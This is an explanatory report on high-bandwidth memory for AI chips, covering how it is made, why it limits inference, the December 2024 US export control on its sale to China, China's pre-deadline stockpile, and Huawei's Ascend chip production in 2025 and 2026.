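# Can controls on high-bandwidth memory slow frontier AI development?

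## What high-bandwidth memory does and who makes it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits beside the processor in most leading artificial-intelligence chips. It holds the AI model that the chip is running and feeds it to the processor at trillions of bytes a second. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. They do so in a handful of facilities in East Asia, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026). Since December 2024 the United States has restricted HBM sales to China to slow the country's production of AI chips. Whether such a restriction can slow frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, depends first on what the memory does and how hard it is to make or replace.

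### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM is made from dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones, laptops and servers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away and needs constant refreshing. Manufacturers print the memory circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A factory's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. Yield is the share of manufactured units that work. A factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month at a 45% yield produces as many working dies as one that starts 50,000 at 90%.

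In an ordinary server, the DRAM sits in modules some distance from the processor and connects to it through a narrow link. This limits memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that a standard DDR5 server module delivers about 51 gigabytes (GB) a second, while one stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, delivers about 1,638 GB a second, or about 32 times as much.

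Most of that difference comes from the number of wires. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that each HBM wire signals at only a mediocre speed, but more than 1,000 of them connect an HBM3E stack to the processor next to it. A normal circuit board has no room for wiring that dense, so the memory and the processor sit together on an interposer, a flat piece, usually of silicon, that carries very fine connections between them. The wires also have to be short, so the memory must lie directly against the edge of the processor, and other connections already take up two of the processor's four edges. Designers fit enough memory into the remaining space by stacking it vertically.

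A finished stack has 4 to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical electrical connections that pass through each die, carry power and data up and down the stack. The TSVs take up space on each die. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for DDR4 from a comparable process. A wafer of HBM therefore yields far fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

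An ordinary DRAM wafer goes through about 700 process steps, and HBM adds about 19 more, according to Applied Materials' *HBM*, an account by the American company that makes much of the equipment. Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, gives the order of the main ones:

1. The factory etches holes about 5 micrometres wide into the front of the wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These become the TSVs.
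2. It adds the layers of metal wiring and then forms tiny solder bumps on the front.
3. It fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back until the copper shows. In a 16-die HBM4 stack each DRAM die ends up only 20 to 25 micrometres thick.
4. It forms bumps on the back, removes the carrier and cuts the wafer into dies.
5. Machines stack the dies on the base die, join the bumps and seal the stack in moulding compound.

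The makers do the last step differently. Samsung and Micron press each die into place under heat, one layer at a time, with a film between the layers. SK Hynix stacks all the dies, melts the bumps together in one pass and fills the gaps with a liquid compound. For 12-die stacks, it also presses each layer lightly. Hsu credits this method for SK Hynix's lead in yield and performance.

One bad joint can ruin every die in a stack, so small error rates compound as stacks get taller. In a simple model from Patel and colleagues, if each joint succeeds with probability *p*, a stack with *n* joints succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per joint, 92% of 8-die stacks survive, 89% of 12-die stacks and 85% of 16-die stacks. At 95%, the figures are 66%, 54% and 44%. Real losses grow faster than the model implies, because a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can add up over twelve.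 A newcomer whose bonding is only a little worse than SK Hynix's therefore discards a much larger share of its output.

A company that already makes good DRAM has mastered most of the steps in making HBM, which weakens export controls, but it still needs a few specialised machines, which controls can restrict. Patel and colleagues name the tools for forming TSVs as the main bottleneck when a factory converts from DRAM to HBM. Some of the specialised machines come from very few suppliers. The Korean firm Hanmi had a near monopoly on the machines that bond the dies. In April 2025 it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories over an order placed with a rival, and the withdrawal threatened to stop production there within months or even weeks.

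Once a stack has passed its tests, a packaging company mounts it on the interposer next to the logic die, which does the calculations. According to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had about 90% of world capacity for the leading version of this process, known as CoWoS, in December 2024. A failure at this step is expensive because neither the logic die nor the memory can be recovered. Because the two are joined so late, HBM crosses borders as a separate component, and a government can restrict it without restricting the processor.

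### The generations of HBM

Memory makers and chip designers agree on common standards for HBM, and each generation has raised the speed or capacity of a stack, usually both. The figures below are maximums from Ma and Patterson.

| Generation | Year introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | Most dies per stack | Capacity per stack (GB) | Example of an Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
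| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | R100 |

Products often fall short of these limits. Nvidia's H100, for instance, gets 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second from five stacks of HBM3, or 16 GB and 670 GB a second per stack. In August 2026 SK Hynix had 12-die HBM4 in production and was still qualifying the 16-die version, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

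HBM4 also changes the base die. Memory makers produced earlier base dies in their own DRAM factories. SK Hynix now buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, Hsu reports, and Micron is due to do the same for the next version, HBM4E, while Samsung has its own logic factories. Stacks of 20 dies or more will probably need hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly, without solder bumps. The makers have postponed that change more than once because good yields are hard to reach even with two layers.

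### Why bandwidth limits an AI chip

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token the chip has to read through the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. The time this takes sets a floor under the time per token, for which *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the formula

*t* = (*W* + *K*) / *B*

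where *W* is the size of the parameters in bytes, *K* is the size of the stored data about the conversation so far, and *B* is the memory bandwidth.

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), has a *W* of 70 GB, which just fits in the memory of an H100. Reading all the parameters once at 3.35 TB a second takes about 21 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. An H100 can do nearly a thousand trillion operations a second, so it finishes the arithmetic in about 0.14 milliseconds and spends more than 99% of the time waiting for data. Doubling the processor's speed would therefore bring almost no gain, but halving the memory's speed would cut output to 24 tokens a second.

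The stored data, *K*, is called the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the conversation. If the model has 80 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value is 128 numbers at 16 bits, every token of context adds about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 3.3 GB and lowers the ceiling from 48 tokens a second to about 46. At 300,000 tokens, the cache would take up 98 GB, more than the H100 can hold even without the model.

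Operators avoid much of the waste by batching, which means serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch. With 64 users, one pass through the 70 GB produces 64 tokens, and the ceiling for the whole chip rises to about 3,000 tokens a second, although no single user gets more than 48. Past a certain batch size, calculation speed, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the crossover for one version of the H100 at about 214 operations per byte read. A parameter stored at 16 bits occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per user, so the chip needs a batch of roughly 214 to keep its processor fully busy.

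That calculation covers only the parameters. Each user also has a separate cache that the chip cannot share across the batch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reading these caches stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size. *PAPI* (2025) shows the same difference for a 30-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older A100. With a technique that checks eight guessed tokens at once, the layers that hold most of the parameters became limited by calculation speed at a batch size of about 32, but the attention step, which reads the caches, never did.

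Batching also needs free memory. In the example, the parameters leave only 10 GB free on the H100, enough for about 30,000 tokens of cache, or fewer than 500 for each of 64 users. In practice, operators make space by spreading a model over several chips. A chip with too little memory therefore produces each answer more slowly and lets fewer users share the cost. Patel and colleagues observe that limited memory has forced companies to serve reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, in smaller and less economical batches.

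The chip writes the answer in a stage called decode. Before that, it reads the user's prompt in a stage called prefill. Prefill takes more time for arithmetic than for reading from memory, the reverse of decode, because the chip can process all the words of the prompt together and use each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the example model needs about 0.28 seconds of arithmetic on an H100 and 0.02 seconds of reading. *FengHuang* (2025) found that Qwen3, a Chinese model, needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

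*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated how an H100 would run BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, with less memory bandwidth or less computing power. Cutting memory bandwidth by 40% made prefill only 17% slower, and halving computing power made decode only 22% slower. The paper also proposed a prefill chip that uses GDDR, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. In simulation, this chip beat the H100 at prefill by 8% on average, at about half the hardware cost. These results are simulated, mostly for an older type of model, but they suggest that a country short of HBM could save it for decode and use cheaper memory in its prefill chips.

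Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, resembles prefill because the chip works through many tokens at once and calculation is usually the limit. It still needs plenty of memory capacity to hold the parameters, intermediate results and running statistics. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making those attempts is decode. Patel and colleagues point out that the growing role of reinforcement learning makes training as a whole more like running a model. A memory shortage therefore affects serving users and reinforcement learning more than pre-training.

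No other memory on the market does the same job well. Ordinary DRAM and LPDDR, the low-power version found in phones, are far slower. SRAM, which is built into the processor itself, is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon that little of it fits. Ma and Patterson note that two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, built AI chips around SRAM alone and later had to add external DRAM as models became too large. The need for bandwidth is also rising because processors have improved faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the calculating speed of Nvidia's chips grew 80-fold by one measure, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

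### Who makes HBM and what it costs

SK Hynix took 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, the investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027 because of its HBM4, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

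The lead has shifted quickly among the three companies, but no fourth has joined them. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures. This is partly because there was little demand for HBM at first. Wang recounts that SK Hynix earned negligible sums from it for years, and Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019. Chinese firms stayed out of a market that looked small, and they fell behind mainly because they underinvested, before any controls on HBM existed.

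HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every cost were at an extreme of its range. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the B200's memory costs $2,900 and its logic dies $900.

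HBM supply is also tight. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the same four designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM by value but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Factories that make advanced logic could in principle have shifted output from phones and other products to AI chips, but there was no such reserve of HBM. This makes HBM a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace.

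### Export controls and what "slow" means

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the American controls. Its basic tool is the licence, a permission to export a particular item to a particular buyer. A control can apply to a type of product, so that anyone sending it to a given country needs a licence, or to a company. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell to these organisations, and the Bureau usually refuses to grant one.

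Most HBM comes from South Korea, where American law would not normally apply. But the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. A broader form of the rule also covers equipment that contains a chip made with such technology. Every advanced memory factory depends on American tools, so the United States can forbid a Korean company to ship a Korean product to China. The December 2024 rule on HBM relies on this authority.

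When people say that a control on high-bandwidth memory "slows" AI, they may mean that the target country makes fewer AI chips. This effect is the most direct and the easiest to estimate, because a chip that needs eight stacks of memory cannot be finished with six.

They may instead mean that the country has less total computing power. Epoch AI points out that this depends on the performance of each chip as well as the number of chips. It also depends on what the country can buy or rent abroad. A country that makes half as many chips loses no computing power if it imports the rest, but it does lose some if it keeps up its numbers by fitting slower memory. Analysts often count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A count based on calculation speed alone overrates chips with weak memory, which may do well at prefill and badly at decode.

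Slowing AI development may also mean that a given capability, such as writing software at the level of a skilled engineer, arrives later. This kind of slowing matters most for AI governance and is the hardest to measure. Suppose a developer's computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor *g* each year, and a control leaves the developer with a fraction *f* of what it would have had. If capability follows computing power, the delay in years is log(1/*f*) / log(*g*). With fourfold yearly growth, losing half the computing power delays the developer by six months, and losing three quarters delays it by a year. The delay stays the same if computing power keeps growing at the old rate, and lengthens every year if the control also lowers the growth rate. A large cut in chip production can therefore delay capability by a short time, and a developer can shorten the delay further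 by learning from its rivals' published methods.

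## The December 2024 export control and the stockpile built before it

On 2 December 2024 the US government put HBM on its list of controlled goods for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains the legal text, along with new restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The rule took effect the same day, but companies that sold HBM had until 31 December to comply. Chinese buyers had already been stockpiling HBM for months, and they apparently bought several million more stacks in the four weeks before the deadline.

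### The threshold

The Bureau did not define the controlled memory by generation, such as HBM2 or HBM3. It used a figure called memory bandwidth density:

*d* = *B* / *A*

where *B* is the bandwidth of a stack in GB a second and *A* is the area that the stack covers in square millimetres. Anyone who exports a stack with a *d* above 2 to China needs a licence. If the stack sits inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the package. According to the Bureau, every HBM stack in production at the time was above the threshold.

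A chip designer could easily have gotten around a limit on bandwidth alone by buying more small, slow stacks at little extra cost. Dividing bandwidth by area removes that option, because a stack with half the bandwidth and half the area has the same bandwidth density.

AnandTech's *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips* lists SK Hynix's HBM2 at 7.75 by 11.87 mm, or about 92 square millimetres, with a bandwidth of 256 GB a second. Dividing bandwidth by area gives 2.8 GB a second per square millimetre, which is high enough to require a licence. ServeTheHome lists HBM2E at 460 GB a second in a package of about 10 by 11 mm, which works out to 4.2 GB a second per square millimetre.

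| Stack | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Area (square mm) | Density | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation HBM | 128 | 40 | 3.2 | Controlled, exception possible |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Controlled, exception possible |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 | 92 (assumed) | 3.34 | Controlled, no exception |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Controlled, no exception |

The data for the faster version of HBM2 comes from AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance*, and the density calculated from it assumes that the stack's area did not increase. The result for HBM2E is more certain, even though its area is approximate, because a stack would have to cover more than 139 square millimetres for its bandwidth density to fall below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, and more than 230 square millimetres to fall outside the control.

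The control applies to HBM sold as a separate component. It exempts HBM that a packaging company has mounted beside a processor, because the Bureau relies on its AI chip controls to cover the finished product. Some sellers later exploited this exemption by attaching HBM to very simple chips.

### The exception for weaker memory

The last column of the table refers to a licence exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. Under this exception, a seller can ship HBM to China without applying for a licence, on several conditions:

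- The seller has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and has no Chinese parent company.
- The company that designed the finished chip buys the memory directly. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
- The seller ships the memory straight to the packaging site, which cannot be in a facility that makes advanced chips.
- If an American or allied company runs the packaging site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing and the seller cannot explain why, it must report this to the Bureau within 60 days.
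- The finished chip stays below the limits that apply to AI chips.

The last condition keeps the memory out of Chinese AI chips. The Bureau scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip is over the limit if it scores 4,800 or more, which is equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100 is about three times as fast. Lower limits apply to chips that pack their computing power into a small area of silicon.

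The control starts at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit of the exception, but early accounts of the rule often confused the two thresholds. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* reported that memory exported to China had to stay below 3.3, and estimated that HBM2 would therefore escape the control. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also said the country-wide control started at 3.3. It correctly explained that buyers could not use the older memory in AI chips, and US officials told CSIS they meant to allow HBM2 sales under strict checks.

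Other summaries described the controls by memory generation. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* described an effective ban on HBM2E and above, which is roughly right for a buyer who meets the conditions of the exception. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the controls covered anything "more advanced than HBM2E". That would leave out HBM2E, which Huawei was using in its Ascend 910B AI chip at the time, according to Rhodium Group.

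### Who needs a licence

The licence requirement covers shipments to Macau and to 24 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. Huawei therefore cannot avoid the requirement by buying the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam, to take an example from CSIS. The Bureau presumes it will refuse a licence, but it presumes it will approve one for companies without a parent in the restricted countries, such as an American company with a factory in China.

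The Bureau applied the control to the Korean makers by extending a foreign direct product rule that it had introduced for AI chips in 2022. The extended rule covers all HBM made by Samsung and SK Hynix because, as CSIS notes, both companies make all their chips with American equipment.

Allied governments won exemptions, but only for chipmaking equipment. The rule lists 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, whose companies can generally ship the newly controlled tools from home without an American licence. The Bureau expected these governments to apply their own controls. Other countries can qualify by adding the tools to their control lists and judging licence applications as strictly as the United States does. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33. Officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant to encourage South Korea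 to join the existing arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

The HBM control has no country exemptions, so Samsung needs the US government's permission to send HBM from South Korea to China. By contrast, a Dutch company that exports a lithography machine from the Netherlands to China answers mainly to the Dutch government. The control on memory therefore depends less on allied cooperation than the controls on the equipment used to make it. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands have often matched American equipment controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese factories have used the delays to order years' worth of machines.

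### The new definition of advanced DRAM

The December rule also changed the test for whether a memory factory counts as advanced. The test matters because American suppliers need a licence to send almost anything to a Chinese factory that they know makes advanced chips. Before the rule, DRAM counted as advanced if its "half-pitch", a measure of the spacing of its circuits, was 18 nanometres or less. This definition did not cover HBM at all, and the Bureau found that a factory could keep its half-pitch above 18 nanometres and still make much denser memory by using a more compact memory cell or stacking dies.

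The new definition classed DRAM as advanced if each memory cell covered less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the memory held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint, so every added die raises it. A single HBM3 die from SK Hynix holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, below the limit, but a stack of eight holds about 1.3. Even a 4 GB stack of HBM2 exceeds the limit, at 0.35. A Chinese company that used older DRAM to make HBM would therefore count as an advanced producer. The Bureau seems to have revised these two criteria in January 2025, so the figures here describe the rule as first published.

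The Bureau wanted the change to prevent future workarounds, particularly the production of HBM for AI chips. It said it did not intend the change to affect factories that were making ordinary DRAM at the time.

The rule also restricted sales to China of two kinds of etching machine that HBM makers need. The first cuts the deep holes for TSVs, and the second removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the finished connections. The control on the first kind applies to machines that can etch silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute, keep the depth even to within 2% across the wafer and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The Bureau chose these limits to cover machines fit for mass production and exclude those used in older processes.

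A second foreign direct product rule extends these limits to machines made outside the United States. The Bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, but left out CXMT, the Chinese company with the best prospects of making HBM in volume.

### Why memory came two years after AI chips

Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and the Bureau said it wanted the HBM control "to slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". The broader purpose, as with the earlier chip controls, was to keep advanced AI from helping the Chinese armed forces, weapons designers, hackers and surveillance agencies. Slowing indigenization is a modest goal. A control that delayed Chinese chip production by a few years would meet it, even if China eventually became self-sufficient.

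The first controls, in October 2022, covered finished AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips, and the Bureau tightened them a year later. They applied to HBM inside a controlled Nvidia processor but not to HBM sold on its own, which Chinese companies could still buy in what CSIS called "massive volumes". The Next Platform was surprised that the 2024 control had taken so long.

A likely reason for the delay is that the earlier controls were supposed to deprive Chinese designers of advanced logic dies, and they would have had little use for the memory without them. By 2024 that plan was visibly failing. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing such dies on older machines, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. Memory was an obvious next target because Chinese companies could not yet make enough of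 it.

Rhodium Group called the whole December package a "big bet" because American controls had so far sped up China's state-backed drive to replace foreign suppliers. This concern partly applies to HBM, since a ban gives Chinese chip designers a reason to buy from a domestic maker whose product they would otherwise reject. But that maker needs years to expand production, and until then the designers have only the foreign memory they already hold.

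### How Chinese companies built the stockpile

According to AI Frontiers, the US government had been signalling for nine months that it would restrict HBM, so Chinese companies had warning from about March 2024. Rhodium Group cites reports that Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers had been stockpiling HBM since early that year.

Samsung was willing to sell to Chinese buyers because it was struggling to meet Nvidia's standards for the newest HBM and had memory to sell elsewhere. Wang put China's share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue at 20%. SK Hynix and Micron had less reason to look for Chinese customers because they sold mostly to Nvidia and other foreign companies. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's Chinese customers then passed the memory on to Huawei.

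The rule came out on 2 December and gave HBM sellers 29 days to comply. The Bureau said it had delayed compliance dates, where national security allowed, so that companies could classify their products and prepare, but a section on software keys, which unlock chip-design programs and other software, applied immediately. Rhodium Group predicted "a furious rush" to buy HBM before the deadline.

In the best-known estimate of what followed, Patel and colleagues put China's total stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including about 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. On these figures, Samsung supplied the other 4.4 million at other times, and the remaining 1.6 million stacks came from other companies or by indirect routes.

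Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips if none are wasted. AI Frontiers assumes that 70% of packaged Chinese AI chips work. At that yield, the same stock would produce about 1.1 million working chips.

The 7 million stacks from the final month would be enough for 875,000 chips before such losses, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. If their estimate is right, an immediate compliance date would have removed more than half of the stockpile and could have brought the shortage forward by many months. They expected the foreign memory to run out by about the end of 2025, a year after the ban began.

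### How reliable the estimate is

Samsung does not publish the number of stacks it sells to each country, so analysts have to infer it from sources such as company accounts, trade statistics, prices and industry contacts. Patel and colleagues draw on company reports and SemiAnalysis's own data. In one case, they judged that an indirect route into China had closed after the revenue of the companies involved returned to normal. Revenue data can reveal an unusual surge in sales, but converting revenue into stacks requires guessing the price and which generation of memory the customers bought.

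The 7 million figure is especially uncertain. It implies that Samsung shipped about 240,000 stacks a day, presumably largely from existing inventory. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter", so some of the 7 million may have left in October or November. Any memory sold before 2 December would have reached China even if the Bureau had enforced the rule at once, so it should not be attributed to the compliance gap.

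Later accounts do not independently confirm the total. AI Frontiers also gives 13 million stacks, but says Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million from Samsung before the announcement, followed by the 7 million in the final month. That attributes the entire stock to Samsung, whereas Patel and colleagues attribute 1.6 million stacks to other suppliers and routes. The totals are so similar that both accounts probably rely on the same research.

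Wang's figures also support the view that Chinese companies bought much more memory than they used, though they cannot confirm a total of 13 million. He reports that Chinese chips accounted for about 1% of the world's HBM use in 2024, while China provided a fifth of Samsung's HBM revenue. Samsung's share of world HBM revenue was 15% in the second quarter of 2025, after the ban and at a low point for the company. Even if its share had been that low in 2024, its sales to China would have been 3% of the world total, three times the share used by Chinese chips. The comparison is rough because one figure measures revenue and the other probably measures quantity.

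The price gives another check on the stockpile's size. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. At that price, all 11.4 million stacks from Samsung would have cost about $1.6 billion. If they made up a fifth of Samsung's HBM revenue for 2024, that revenue would have been about $8 billion, twice the $4 billion that Wang gives for the whole world market in 2023. That is possible in such a fast-growing market, but Wang wrote before the December sales were known, and some of the stacks may date from before 2024. These checks make a stockpile of many millions of stacks believable, but they are too rough to distinguish between, say, 9 million and 13 million stacks, a difference that would supply half a million Ascend 910C chips.

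### What has changed since

In 2025 China asked the United States to relax the HBM control as part of trade talks. Patel and colleagues point out that the Chinese negotiators did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, and they take this as evidence that memory had become the main limit on Chinese chip production. The request suggests that the control was hurting China. It is weaker evidence that memory was the tightest limit, because negotiators also choose requests they think the other side might grant. Patel and colleagues argue for keeping the ban and enforcing it more strictly.

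Two later decisions softened related US policy without changing the rule for separate HBM stacks. In November 2025 the Bureau suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year. Under that rule, if a company on the Entity List held a majority stake in another business, that business would have faced the same restrictions as its owner. The suspension probably matters more for equipment than for HBM, since the HBM control already covers any company with a Chinese parent. The government also decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a finished chip that contains HBM.

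In February 2026, AI Frontiers still treated the ban on separate HBM stacks as in force and reported no change to its threshold. The Bureau could have changed the terms since then. A temporary licence in the original rule allows companies from outside the restricted countries to keep sending HBM to sites in China for assembly, testing and similar work, provided that any AI chips made with it go to permitted customers elsewhere. The licence expires on 31 December 2026 unless the Bureau extends it. After that, these companies would have to apply for individual licences, and under the 2024 rule the Bureau would review those applications with a presumption of approval. The expiry would not give Huawei or other Chinese chip designers any new access to foreign HBM.

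## Huawei's AI chips under the memory limit

Huawei has a larger share of China's AI chip market than any other Chinese designer, so output of its Ascend chips is the best available test of whether the HBM ban reduces chip production. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Ascend production would fall by more than half in 2026, when the foreign memory ran out. Estimates made in 2026 show production nearly doubling instead. HBM stayed scarce, but Huawei used a slower memory that was easier to get in half of its chips.

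### The forecast of 300,000 chips

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Huawei had enough logic dies to make more, but not enough memory to use them all right away. It had a stock of dies from TSMC, and SMIC alone was on course to make enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B.

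They expected more logic dies and less memory in 2026. CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If memory were not scarce, there would be enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs. They calculated that SMIC could supply millions of dies from 20,000 wafers a month, and its advanced capacity was heading for 60,000 wafers a month.

The forecast assumed that no smuggled HBM would reach Huawei. Patel and colleagues also ruled out LPDDR and GDDR, two slower types of memory, which they judged unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning and for serving models on a large scale.

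### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI reached its figure by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Bandwidth per chip (TB per second) |
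|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or something similar, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 1.6 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 3.2 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4 |

In its estimate for the 910C, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same yield. Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs because HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

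The figures for the 950 are less certain. The 750,000 figure comes from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's planned shipments. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled quantities from jumps in two distributors' revenue, and it calls the result highly speculative. Huawei has promised the 950DT only for the fourth quarter of 2026, so a delay of a few months could push up to 320,000 chips, a fifth of the total, into 2027.

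If Epoch AI is right, Patel and colleagues were close on Chinese HBM. They forecast enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch estimates enough for 240,000. Another 510,000 chips use foreign HBM, which their forecast left out, though they also expected the stockpile to run out sooner than it did. Their main error was to dismiss slower memory, which the remaining 750,000 chips use.

Without the 950PR, Huawei would make slightly fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. The total amount of HBM in its chips also seems to have fallen, from about 93 million GB in 2025 to about 86 million GB in 2026, based on 64 GB in each 910B, 128 GB in each 910C and 96 GB in each 950DT.

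The number of chips rose by 86% from 2025 to 2026, but computing power rose by only about 50%, assuming a 910B is worth half a 910C. Epoch AI estimates the 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Each 950 counts as about half an H100, which implies about 0.8 for each 910C. With the 910B at half that, the 2025 chips come to roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents.

The 950 scores below the older 910C partly because its two logic dies are smaller, about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get better yields from SMIC, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect. The 910C also cannot do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so Epoch AI rates it on its 16-bit speed, which inflates its score.

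### One processor with two kinds of memory

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, so they calculate at the same speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, when the chip reads a prompt, and gave it 128 GB of memory. The 950DT is for decode, when the chip writes the answer, and for training. It comes with 96 or 144 GB.

In a September 2025 keynote, Huawei said the 950PR would also suit the recommendation systems behind online shops and social media, which, like prefill, need less memory bandwidth. It described the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, as its own low-cost form of HBM.

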